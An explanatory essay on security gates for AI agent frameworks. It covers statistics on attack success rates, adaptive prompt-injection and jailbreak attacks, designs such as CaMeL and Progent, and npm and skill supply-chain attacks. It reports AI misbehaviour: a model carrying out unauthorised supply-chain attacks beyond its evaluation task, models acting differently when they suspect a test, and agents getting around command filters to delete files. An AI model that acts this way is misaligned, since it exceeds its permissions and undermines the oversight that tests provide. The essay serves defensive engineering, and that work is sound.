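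Facebook's developers gave two reasons why warnings about old code are harder to act on. The developer has to drop their current problem and recall another one, whereas in code review they are already thinking about the code. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old flaw, since whoever wrote the code may have left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that late warnings usually go into a task list, where one engineer can easily have hundreds of items.

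The gap is too large for chance to explain, even with only 20 to 30 issues in the first group. However, the nightly list covered the whole app, including code that had been running for some time, while the review comments covered only problems that the change had introduced. Developers may care more about new problems. The type of warning also mattered. Even in code review, only about half of the warnings about concurrency errors (parts of a program interfering with each other when they run at the same time) led to a fix. The fix rate also measures whether developers acted, not whether the product ended up with fewer vulnerabilities. The study is good evidence against sending developers a separate list, but it provides little evidence about gates that block a release, because Infer's comments didn't block anything.

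Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security flaws in its website code, comes closer to a real gate. Facebook sorts Zoncolan's warnings by how reliable they are. The most reliable appear as comments on the developer's change. Less certain ones go to an on-call security engineer, who checks them and can block the change. The rest go into a database that security specialists search. A person confirms the flaw before anyone's work stops. This removes most of the false-alarm problem but takes up a specialist's time.

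Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe flaws during code review and 122 in code that had already been merged, although only about a third of its warning categories ran during review. These numbers don't measure the effect of blocking. Facebook had picked its best-performing categories for code review, and the 122 may include old flaws that a new rule exposed. Developers would also have fixed some of the 211 after a comment alone.

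A company could directly test whether blocking works by choosing at random, for each category of warning, whether to block the change or only comment on it. It could then compare how many flaws reached users, how long changes waited and how often developers overrode a block. Until someone does this, the sensible policy is to comment by default and block only on warnings that are almost always right.

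### What a clean test shows about a model

Most release gates rely on a test that gives the same answer every time. If a fixed SQL injection flaw comes back, the test for it fails on every run. A model can refuse an attacker's instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so a test of its behaviour produces a rate, and the team has to decide how much confidence a good result justifies.

Suppose a team runs 300 different attacks against its agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this chance is about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is smaller, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attack succeeds, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

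A 1% attack success rate is not safe if attackers can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows both calculations for other numbers of tests.

| Tests, none of which succeeded | Highest rate that fits (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 independent tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
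| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. But a team would need about 30,000 clean tests to promise that a persistent attacker has at most a 1% chance of success.

Chance also makes the gate unreliable. If the rule is "no successful attacks in 300 tests", a model with a true attack success rate of 0.5% passes 22% of the time. If the team reruns the gate whenever the model fails, the model has a 72% chance of passing at least once in five runs. A much better model, with a rate of 0.05%, still fails 14% of the time, so developers have a legitimate reason to suspect bad luck and try again. The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and count the results of every run.

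Real attempts are not independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface found that a single attack got through 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 86% chance of success within ten tries and near certainty within 200. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some attacks probably work almost at once in some situations and never in others, so an average rate can hide a situation where an attack nearly always works. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

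In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. An attack success rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, so the team behind an agent framework can't rely on the model maker's figure without testing the model with the framework's tools.

### When attackers adapt

The calculation above also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests, which is a poor assumption when attackers are trying to get through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its maker's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested only fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power.

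Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes in the automatic scoring don't explain the result.

The 90% figure is for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, using the method the researchers expected to work best against each defence. An ordinary criminal would probably do worse. The researchers also warn that their figures aren't comparable across defences, because they tested each one the way its original paper did. The original claims still don't hold, because a defence that works only until someone studies it gives little protection once an agent is popular enough to be worth attacking.

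A release gate can therefore use a fixed list of attacks to detect when an old weakness returns, but not to show that the attack success rate is low. To estimate that rate, testers have to be free to change their approach after each failure, and the team should publish how much time and computing power they had. Finding no successful attacks in 3,000 tests is much stronger evidence if the testers were adapting throughout.

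### The rates in system cards

Model makers publish attack success rates for their own models in system cards, which report test results. OpenAI's rates are low for direct attacks, in which the user writes the malicious instruction. They are much higher for indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in an email, a web page or the output of a tool. Indirect attacks matter more for agents because a stranger can carry them out.

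TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in October.

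| Model and attack | Success rate | Chance of a success in 10 independent tries | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | 2.87% | 25% | 95% |

I calculated the figures in the last two columns, and they are probably too high for repeated attacks on one agent, as the Opus 4.6 results suggest. TechRepublic also points out that the rates describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. An attacker has to get the text in front of the agent, and the agent has to have access to something worth stealing. The drop from 3.77% to 2.87% indicates progress only if OpenAI used equally hard attacks both times.

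In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its "most robust model to date" on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, compared with its own earlier models. A ranking like this helps a framework team choose between models, but a release gate also needs a failure rate, because the best model so far may still fail too often for an agent that can make payments.

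### When the model changes but the code does not

A conventional program behaves the same way until someone changes its code, its settings or something it depends on. An agent's behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the framework's developers change nothing. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published test results for an update to GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, and on 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*. A framework team that had tested the October model had a new one to test within six weeks.

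Newer models can be less safe in some respects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a jailbreak test. Some of the apparent failures were automatic grader errors, but the rest seemed to reflect a real regression on requests for help with illegal acts.

A release gate that tested only for jailbreaks would have passed GPT-6 Astra as an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it got worse on another measure. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The model's task in these simulations was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and its attacks went beyond what that task allowed. AISI had turned off the filters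 that normally block such activity, so the result reflects what the model attempts, not what customers would see.

Detecting a decline in security can take thousands of tests. If an update doubled the true attack success rate from 1% to 2%, a team would need about 2,300 tests of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Grader errors make this harder. If the grader wrongly counts 1% of safe responses as successful attacks, 3,000 tests produce about 30 false successes, compared with the three real ones expected at a true rate of 0.1%. A person should check every recorded success and a sample of the recorded failed attacks, since the grader can also miss real successes.

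Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1, a judge found signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. The audits covered general behaviour, so the share may differ in prompt-injection tests. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a release gate will underestimate how often attacks succeed in real use.

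In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Companies still stop work on models because of safety requirements. OpenAI says that it put Astra through a blocking alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. In a separate account, OpenAI describes restarting a large training run on 28 August, after a pause, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. This shows that a gate can delay an expensive project. Whether the resulting models do less harm is a separate question. OpenAI changed many other things at the same time, so any reduction in harm would be hard to attribute to the gate, as with Microsoft's early bulletin counts.

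### What a gate for an agent framework could contain

No outcome study supports a particular gate for agent frameworks. But the known flaws and the arithmetic above suggest that a workable design would run checks with definite answers on every change, block any change that fails them, and run tests of model behaviour less often.

| Check | What a pass shows | When to run it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
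| Regression tests for fixed flaws | The old attack no longer works | Every code change | Block the change |
| Permission tests without the model | The framework refuses forbidden tool calls | Every code change | Block the change |
| Attack tests with each supported model | The attack rate is probably below a stated limit | Every release, and every change of model, standing instructions or tools | Restrict the agent's tools or stop supporting that model |

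Regression tests repeat the attack that a fix was supposed to stop. They should cover every place where the same mistake could occur, such as each of OpenClaw's messaging adapters. These tests rarely give false alarms, so they are good candidates for blocking a release.

In a permission test, a short script replaces the model and makes the most harmful tool calls an attacker might want. For the email agent, the script would try to send the owner's access keys to a new address, and the test passes if the framework holds the message until the owner approves it. The attacker's wording doesn't affect the result, because the test assumes the attacker already controls the model. The test also gives the same result on every run, so one failure is enough to block a change.

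Agents that share an account need a further permission test. Wang and colleagues, in their study of agents that analyse company databases, warn that an agent may connect through a service account with broader rights than the person using it. A test could request a salary table on behalf of an ordinary employee and check that the database denies the request. Permission tests can miss other attacks that Wang and colleagues describe, in which each query is legitimate but the answers together reveal something confidential.

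Teams have few examples of such tests to copy. In their review, Hossain and colleagues counted 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences, and only 3.5% of the papers covered the security of code execution.

Attack test results should include a confidence interval for the success rate on each supported model. Suppose 12 of 400 adaptive attacks succeed, a rate of 3% with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the limit is 5%, the measured rate passes but the upper end of the interval doesn't. A cautious team would use the upper end, and could then run more tests to narrow the interval or give the agent fewer powers.

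These tests are too slow to run on every code change. Running 3,000 tests on each of five supported models, at two minutes a test, would take 500 hours if run one at a time. Facebook aimed to finish Infer's analysis within 15 to 20 minutes, because a warning that arrives after an hour may miss the code review. Even with many tests running at once, the attack tests belong at the release gate. They should also run on a schedule if a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name.

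The right limit depends on what a successful attack could do. An agent that reads one malicious email a day and follows 3% of them has about a 60% chance of following at least one within 30 days. If the permission tests show that the agent can only produce a misleading summary, some owners might accept that risk. For an agent that pays invoices without asking, 3% is far too high, and adding an approval step for new payees would probably help more than months of work to lower the rate to 1%.

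## Is it better to rule out a class of flaw by design?

An approval step for new payees protects an email agent even when its model follows an attacker's instructions. Some of the best evidence in software security supports measures like this, which make a dangerous operation impossible instead of searching for each mistake. After Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent memory errors, the yearly number of such flaws fell from 223 to fewer than 50 in five years. Comparable designs for agents stop nearly all attacks in published tests, but they also reduce the share of tasks agents complete, by anywhere from about 3 percentage points to more than 50.

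### How a language or library prevents a flaw

In C and C++, programmers must make sure that every use of memory is valid. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), an account of Google's experience, explains why careful people still fail at this. A developer notices that a program never releases some memory and adds a statement to release it. Code elsewhere in the program, which the developer has never read, still uses that memory, so the repair creates a vulnerability. Telling developers not to use released memory doesn't prevent this, because the developer didn't know that other code still used it.

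Java and Go release memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects programs that could use memory after releasing it.

Google applied the same idea to SQL injection. Its internal database library accepts queries only as a special type, TrustedSqlString, which developers can build from text written in the program itself or from other trusted sources. The library has no function for adding arbitrary text to a query, so code that tries to paste in a user's input doesn't compile. The input has to be passed separately, as a value that the database never interprets as a command. *Safe Coding* (2025) describes the general method as moving risky operations into a few modules that experts check closely, and using the compiler to keep them out of all other code.

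Google used similar types against cross-site scripting. Ten years before Kern's article, a large application such as Gmail had tens of these flaws a year. By 2024, all the applications built on the new frameworks had a combined total in the low single digits. Some of the remaining flaws came from old components that Google had exempted. A small team maintains the libraries for many thousands of developers.

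These figures come from the company that built the frameworks, and Kern gives ranges instead of yearly counts. But the drop is very large, and the rest of the industry, a rough comparison group, did not see the same improvement. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection still ranked second and third on a 2023 industry list of stubborn weaknesses.

### Android's memory-safety flaws

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Google (2024) reported on its security blog that memory errors caused 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

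The share of memory-safety flaws can fall simply because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September. Dividing each count by its share gives a rough total, and subtracting the count from that total gives a rough estimate of the other flaws.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
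|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 (projected) |
| Share of all Android vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (estimated) | 293 | 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (estimated) | 70 | 114 |

Android's total vulnerabilities roughly halved, while other kinds rose by about 60%. That rise makes it less likely that the total fell because researchers lost interest in Android, as Lipner thought they had in Microsoft's products. If they had, the other flaws should have become rarer too.

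Google was also hardening its existing C and C++ code during these years, and it acknowledges that this may be why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. Android's memory allocator, for example, places guard areas around large blocks of memory, which turn many overflows into crashes. Some of the fall is therefore due to other measures. However, Google had already spent years on patching, protections and fuzzing, and it describes the number of memory-safety flaws in those earlier years as a stubborn plateau.

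Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. This is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but chance alone can't explain the gap. One flaw in 5 million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which is still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

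The bigger weakness is that researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code than in the Rust code. If they had found only a tenth of the Rust flaws, the true density would be 2 per million lines, which is still 500 times lower than in C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain, but only an enormous number of hidden Rust flaws would overturn the result.

Rust also seems to have made development faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and 25% less review time, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google didn't assign the languages at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for newer, more self-contained work that was easier to get right. The comparison also leaves out the effort of training developers and connecting Rust to the older code.

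### Why most of the gain came from new code

Google didn't rewrite Android, and most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Memory-safety flaws still declined, because new code contains far more of them than old code does. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years before someone fixes them, the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ). Google's simulation assumes a lifetime of 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, and new code has 7.4 times as many. With the longer lifetimes measured in a large study of open-source projects, new code has 3.4 times as many. The total therefore falls once developers stop adding flaws, even if the old code stays in place.

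The rate of decline depends on how quickly people find and fix old flaws. An average lifetime of 2.5 years implies that half are gone after 1.7 years, but in OpenBSD the median flaw in the original code survived at least 2.6 years of further auditing. AI-assisted searching may now be exposing old flaws faster. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the estimate above gives for all of 2024. The monthly total includes all kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show whether memory errors have kept declining.

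Compared with the evidence for finding flaws one by one, the Android series is longer, covers a whole product and has a mechanism that explains the result. Kaminsky's tests of Microsoft Office, which had the advantage of being independent, found a fall of similar size after heavy fuzzing. But fuzzing has to continue for as long as developers keep adding flaws, whereas a compiler prevents the same mistake in every new line of code.

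Prevention works only for flaws defined precisely enough for a compiler or library to block. A compiler can't determine whether a manager should be able to read a particular salary. Rust doesn't prevent such mistakes, as the rise in Android's other vulnerabilities illustrates, so design reviews and testing are still necessary.

### What this would have prevented in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks would gain little from Rust itself, because LangChain is mainly written in Python and OpenClaw in TypeScript, and both languages already prevent most memory errors. The approach Google took to SQL injection carries over better, and the benefits should come sooner than they did in Android because nearly all the frameworks' code is new.

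Four designs apply this approach to agents. Least privilege gives each part of the system only the permissions its task requires. Isolation runs code where it can't reach the rest of the computer. A typed command names an operation and lists its inputs separately, so no shell interprets a line of text. Approval outside the model means the framework's own code requests the owner's approval, and nothing the model writes can skip that step.

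OpenClaw's 77 command-policy advisories show why typed operations matter. Suwansathit and colleagues report that attackers got past the check on a command's text by splitting the command across lines or by shortening an option's name, which many programs accept but the check didn't recognise. With a typed operation such as "search this folder for this word", there is no command text to misread. The operation still has to be safe. The standard Unix search command, find, can also run code on the files it finds, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing it with a tool that only searches.

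The table matches known flaws with designs that would probably have prevented them. These matches are inferences from how each flaw worked, since nobody has rebuilt these frameworks to check.

| Design | Flaw it would have prevented | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Typed database queries | LangGraph's SQL injection | Ask for data that the agent may read |
| Typed commands | Most of OpenClaw's command-policy flaws | Misuse an operation the owner allows |
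| A sender type that accepts only permanent IDs | The 13 cases of OpenClaw trusting display names | Take over a trusted person's account |
| Least privilege | Semantic Kernel's file-copying tool, which the model never needed | Misuse tools that the task does need |
| Isolation enforced by the framework | OpenClaw's unchecked Docker settings | Damage or leak files inside the isolated area |
| Approval rules that the agent can't change | The last step of OpenClaw's three-flaw combination | Get a tired owner to approve |

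These limits also protect against a model's own mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them, and prompt injection played a part in 21. People choose which incidents to report, so the counts don't show how often each problem occurs, but a framework that protects files only from attackers would not cover many of the reported cases.

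In 52 reports, a filter failed because it checked a command's text rather than its effect. For instance, if a filter blocks the usual deletion command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. Isolation problems contributed to 41 reports. Isolation was often too strict for legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and it left the files inside the isolated area unprotected.

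Shipped products still rely heavily on filters. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, five came with built-in rules for judging shell commands, and one had about 5,600 lines of code for this. Only Codex CLI and Cursor isolated shell commands by default, and both could offer to rerun a failed command without isolation. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left isolation for the user to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

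Approval can fail the way a filter does if the framework uses text to decide when to ask for it. Shan and colleagues added an approval layer to OpenClaw and tested it with 47 attack scenarios on six models. Without the layer, the agent resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. With it, the range was 19% to 92%, so the lowest score rose by only about one scenario. The layer chose which calls to question partly by matching them against 35 patterns. A rule based on effects, such as asking before any payment to a new account, gives an attacker's wording less influence.

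### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

None of these limits stops a stranger's email from steering the agent within its permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs based on it.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice. In the "plan-then-execute" design, before the model reads any email, it writes a plan to find the invoice, read it and make one payment. If an email contains a hidden instruction to send out the access keys, the instruction has no effect because that step isn't in the plan. But the invoice still supplies the account number, so a stranger who sends a fake invoice could receive the payment.

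The "dual LLM" design uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. The other can't call tools; it reads the invoice and puts the account number in a variable that the planning model can use without seeing its contents. A hidden instruction can therefore mislead the reading model but never reaches the planning model.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, takes this further. The planning model writes a short program, and ordinary code runs it. The system labels each value with where it came from and what the program may do with it, then checks the labels before each tool call. If a rule allowed payments only to accounts the owner has approved, the system would stop the payment to the stranger however convincing the invoice was.

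Much of the protection comes from the labels and rules. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data. Separating the two models only cut the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. CaMeL's strictest tracking cut it to zero, but with precise rules that would be much harder to write for real settings.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze how their designs would apply to ten kinds of agent, but they don't measure the results. Their analyses show how much a strict design can take away. In the safest version of a coding agent, the agent never reads outside documentation directly. A separate model reduces the documentation to a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so the agent loses every explanation and example.

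### How many tasks the agents still complete

AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, measures this trade-off. It gives an agent tools in simulated settings such as banking, travel booking and workplace chat, and runs each task with and without a planted attack. A program checks the final state, for example whether money moved to the attacker's account. This avoids the grading errors that occur when a model judges the result.

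*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original test, against 84% for an undefended agent. It also reports that Progent, which uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to permit, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the task completion rate fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

A later test found much greater drawbacks to CaMeL. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks. The figures below for models without a defence combine the results for the three groups of tasks.

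| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 74% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 58% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 63% | 40% |

CaMeL was also the most secure. Even when the attacker could adapt, no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded with any model, compared with up to 7.7% for Progent. But the gain was small for Claude Haiku 4.5, where adaptive attacks succeeded only about 1.8% of the time with no defence. CaMeL lowered that to 0.5% but reduced task completion by 30 percentage points. The attacks had a small budget, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the undefended model.

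The five models are a likely reason for the gap between this test and the original, because they are mostly small, cheap versions and CaMeL's planner has to write a working program before it has seen any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the planner also needs a description of exactly what each tool returns, which ordinary agents don't need. These descriptions only have to be written once. Larger models may lose fewer tasks, but the test doesn't establish that.

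Defenses also reduce task completion more when tasks are more open-ended. On 60 tasks from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, Progent completed 4 with GPT-4o-mini and 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while undefended agents completed 28 and 22. ROPE, which tracks where values come from, completed 26 and 15. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. Planning is harder still for agents that operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that their plans needed about 41 tool calls each, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

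Asking the model to be careful has less downside than checking its actions, but it is a much weaker defense. In *NOMOS* (2026), marking untrusted text in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request cut it to 31.9%, both with almost no downside. A gate that checked each tool call against a written policy stopped every attack from reaching its goal, but task completion fell by 8.3 percentage points. That drop equals 4 of the 48 test runs, so it could easily be different in a larger test.

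### Do the limits make agents useless?

The main objection is that an agent is useful because of its broad access. Shan and colleagues point out that an agent must be able to run shell commands to compile code, and to download and run outside programs to install software. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

The objection is hardest to answer when the user wants outside text to choose the actions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. A design that ignores all instructions from the page fails the task, and one that follows them may obey an attacker who has edited the page. Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents were most vulnerable on requests like this. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% when the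 user had specified everything.

Better models have not made the limits unnecessary. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For an agent that can move money, that is a good reason to put the limit outside the model.

Many products also don't need an agent that can do anything. A customer-service agent can pick from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and lose little usefulness. An undefended agent under attack also often fails to complete its user's task. When attacks were present, agents completed 61.3% of their tasks with Progent and 54.0% without it.

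Another reply is to let the agent act freely but limit the consequences. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with their usual safeguards, and interrupted the user less. This matters for security because people who see constant approval requests start accepting them without reading or turn them off. In 11 further tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. The developers ran these tests on their own system. Undoing changes also can't help once a secret has leaked.

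The drawbacks above therefore justify applying the strictest limits only to actions that are hard to undo, but not giving up on limits altogether. For the to-do list, the agent could read every item, edit files in a temporary area and draft the messages without interruption. The framework would ask the owner only before the agent sent a message or made a payment.

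## Do controls on third-party components help?

An agent can also do harm through third-party code or instructions in its framework. A small application contains 180 third-party components on average, according to a figure that Zahan and Williams cite, and an agent framework adds skills, tool servers and a language model. Most evidence on controls comes from reconstructing attacks, not from comparing companies with and without the controls. In recent attacks on npm packages, pinning versions and waiting briefly before updating would have protected most users, but a genuine record of a package's origin did not. Scanners for agent skills disagree so often that a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

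### Five controls

A component can be dangerous because of an accidental flaw or because someone has tampered with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of each. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit to compromise more than 2,500 organisations. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders added a backdoor to an update of network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Updating quickly protects users from known flaws, but it also spreads tampered releases.

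| Control | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every component and version in a product | Shows who is affected, but blocks nothing |
| Pinned versions | Install one exact version, often checked against a hash (a fingerprint of the file) | Keep known flaws until someone changes the pin |
| Signed builds with recorded origin | Attach a signed record of the source code and build process behind a file | Can't show that the build process ran honest code |
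| Delayed adoption | Waits some days before installing a new release | Delays fixes, and fails if nobody spots the attack in time |
| Scanning | Searches components for malicious code or known flaws | Misses some attacks and raises false alarms |

The case for inventories rests more on reasoning than on measurement. When a package is found to be malicious, a company with a current inventory can find its affected products in minutes. It still needs to know which versions it installed and when, because the malicious release may already have been replaced.

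### What would have stopped real attacks?

The SolarWinds intruders changed the source code only while the company was building the product. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes how their program waited for the compiler to start, then rewrote a source file. The finished update carried the company's genuine signature. Reproducible builds are meant to expose this kind of tampering, since building the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different file.

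Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, steals a package maintainer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the maintainer's other packages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites Datadog's finding that the November 2025 version compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. That version was designed to destroy files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out the data it had stolen.

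On 11 May 2026, a later version of the worm took six minutes to publish 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages, which are widely used in web development. TanStack had already adopted the usual defences. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, which draws on the project's post-mortem, every maintainer used a second login step, and the project published through its automated build system, so there was no long-lived npm password to steal. The attackers got their code into that system, and the malicious releases had valid records of origin.

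| Attack | Pinned versions | Checking the record of origin | A week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Only until the next update | No, the signature was genuine | Probably not, since it went unnoticed for months |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Yes | Possibly, if users refused releases without a record | Yes, if someone spotted the release in time |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Yes | No, the record was genuine | Very likely |

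These answers are inferences from how each attack worked. A "yes" for pinning assumes that the project had also pinned its indirect dependencies and did not change the pins during the attack.

Records of origin still have some value. Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* says that earlier waves of the attack published packages with stolen npm tokens, and someone publishing from their own computer can't easily produce a record from the victim's build system. But AppSec Santa (2026) notes that a record proves only which process produced a package, so anyone who controls that process can get a valid one.

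The TanStack attack is the best evidence for waiting before adopting new releases. An outside researcher spotted it within 20 minutes, according to AppSec Santa, so even a one-day wait would have protected users if the registry removed the releases promptly. Attacks might still be discovered if everyone waited, since the researcher who spotted this one was not a victim.

Each security tool a project adds is another component that attackers can target. getcommit.dev's *Mini Shai-Hulud Didn’t Need Your Maintainer’s Password* traces the TanStack attack to a campaign that had targeted Trivy, a security scanner, two months earlier.

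### Pinning against patching

Pinning a dependency blocks both malicious updates and security fixes. In the npm study, projects that pinned their dependencies had fewer open vulnerabilities but took longer to replace vulnerable dependencies.

Delays can be more selective. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has let projects set a waiting period since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists the benefits GitHub intended, including a quick response to critical patches and different delays for major and minor releases. The study examines which projects adopt the feature, not whether they suffer fewer attacks.

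Suppose a team installs 500 updates a year, of which 50 fix publicly known vulnerabilities. If attackers ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities, as in the estimate cited earlier, two or three of the 50 fixes close vulnerabilities that attackers will exploit, but the team can't tell in advance which ones. Delaying all 50 by a week would leave the team exposed to those vulnerabilities for an extra week. The other 450 updates are rarely urgent, and any of them could be malicious. The sensible policy is to delay those 450 and install the 50 fixes immediately.

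The exception should depend on an advisory that someone other than the package's publisher has checked. Otherwise an attacker who has taken over a package could label the malicious release a security fix.

### A skill with no malicious code

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent uses to do a task. The framework puts the instructions in the model's prompt, so plain English can do what code does in an ordinary package.

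Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The skill was presented as a source of financial data but had no such function. Its instructions told users to first install a helper program, which the attacker had placed on other websites. The program would have let the attacker run code on the user's computer. OpenClaw installed the skill without a signature check and gave its text the same authority as the owner's instructions, so the agent could pass on the request as a routine installation step. If the user ran the program, OpenClaw's command policy could not block it.

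A scan of the skill for harmful code would have found none, because the harmful program was elsewhere. Flagging every request to install something would cause false alarms, since many honest skills need other software. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced 9% of the false alarms it analysed to ordinary installation steps or outside code. Access to passwords or local files, which many legitimate services need, caused 36%.

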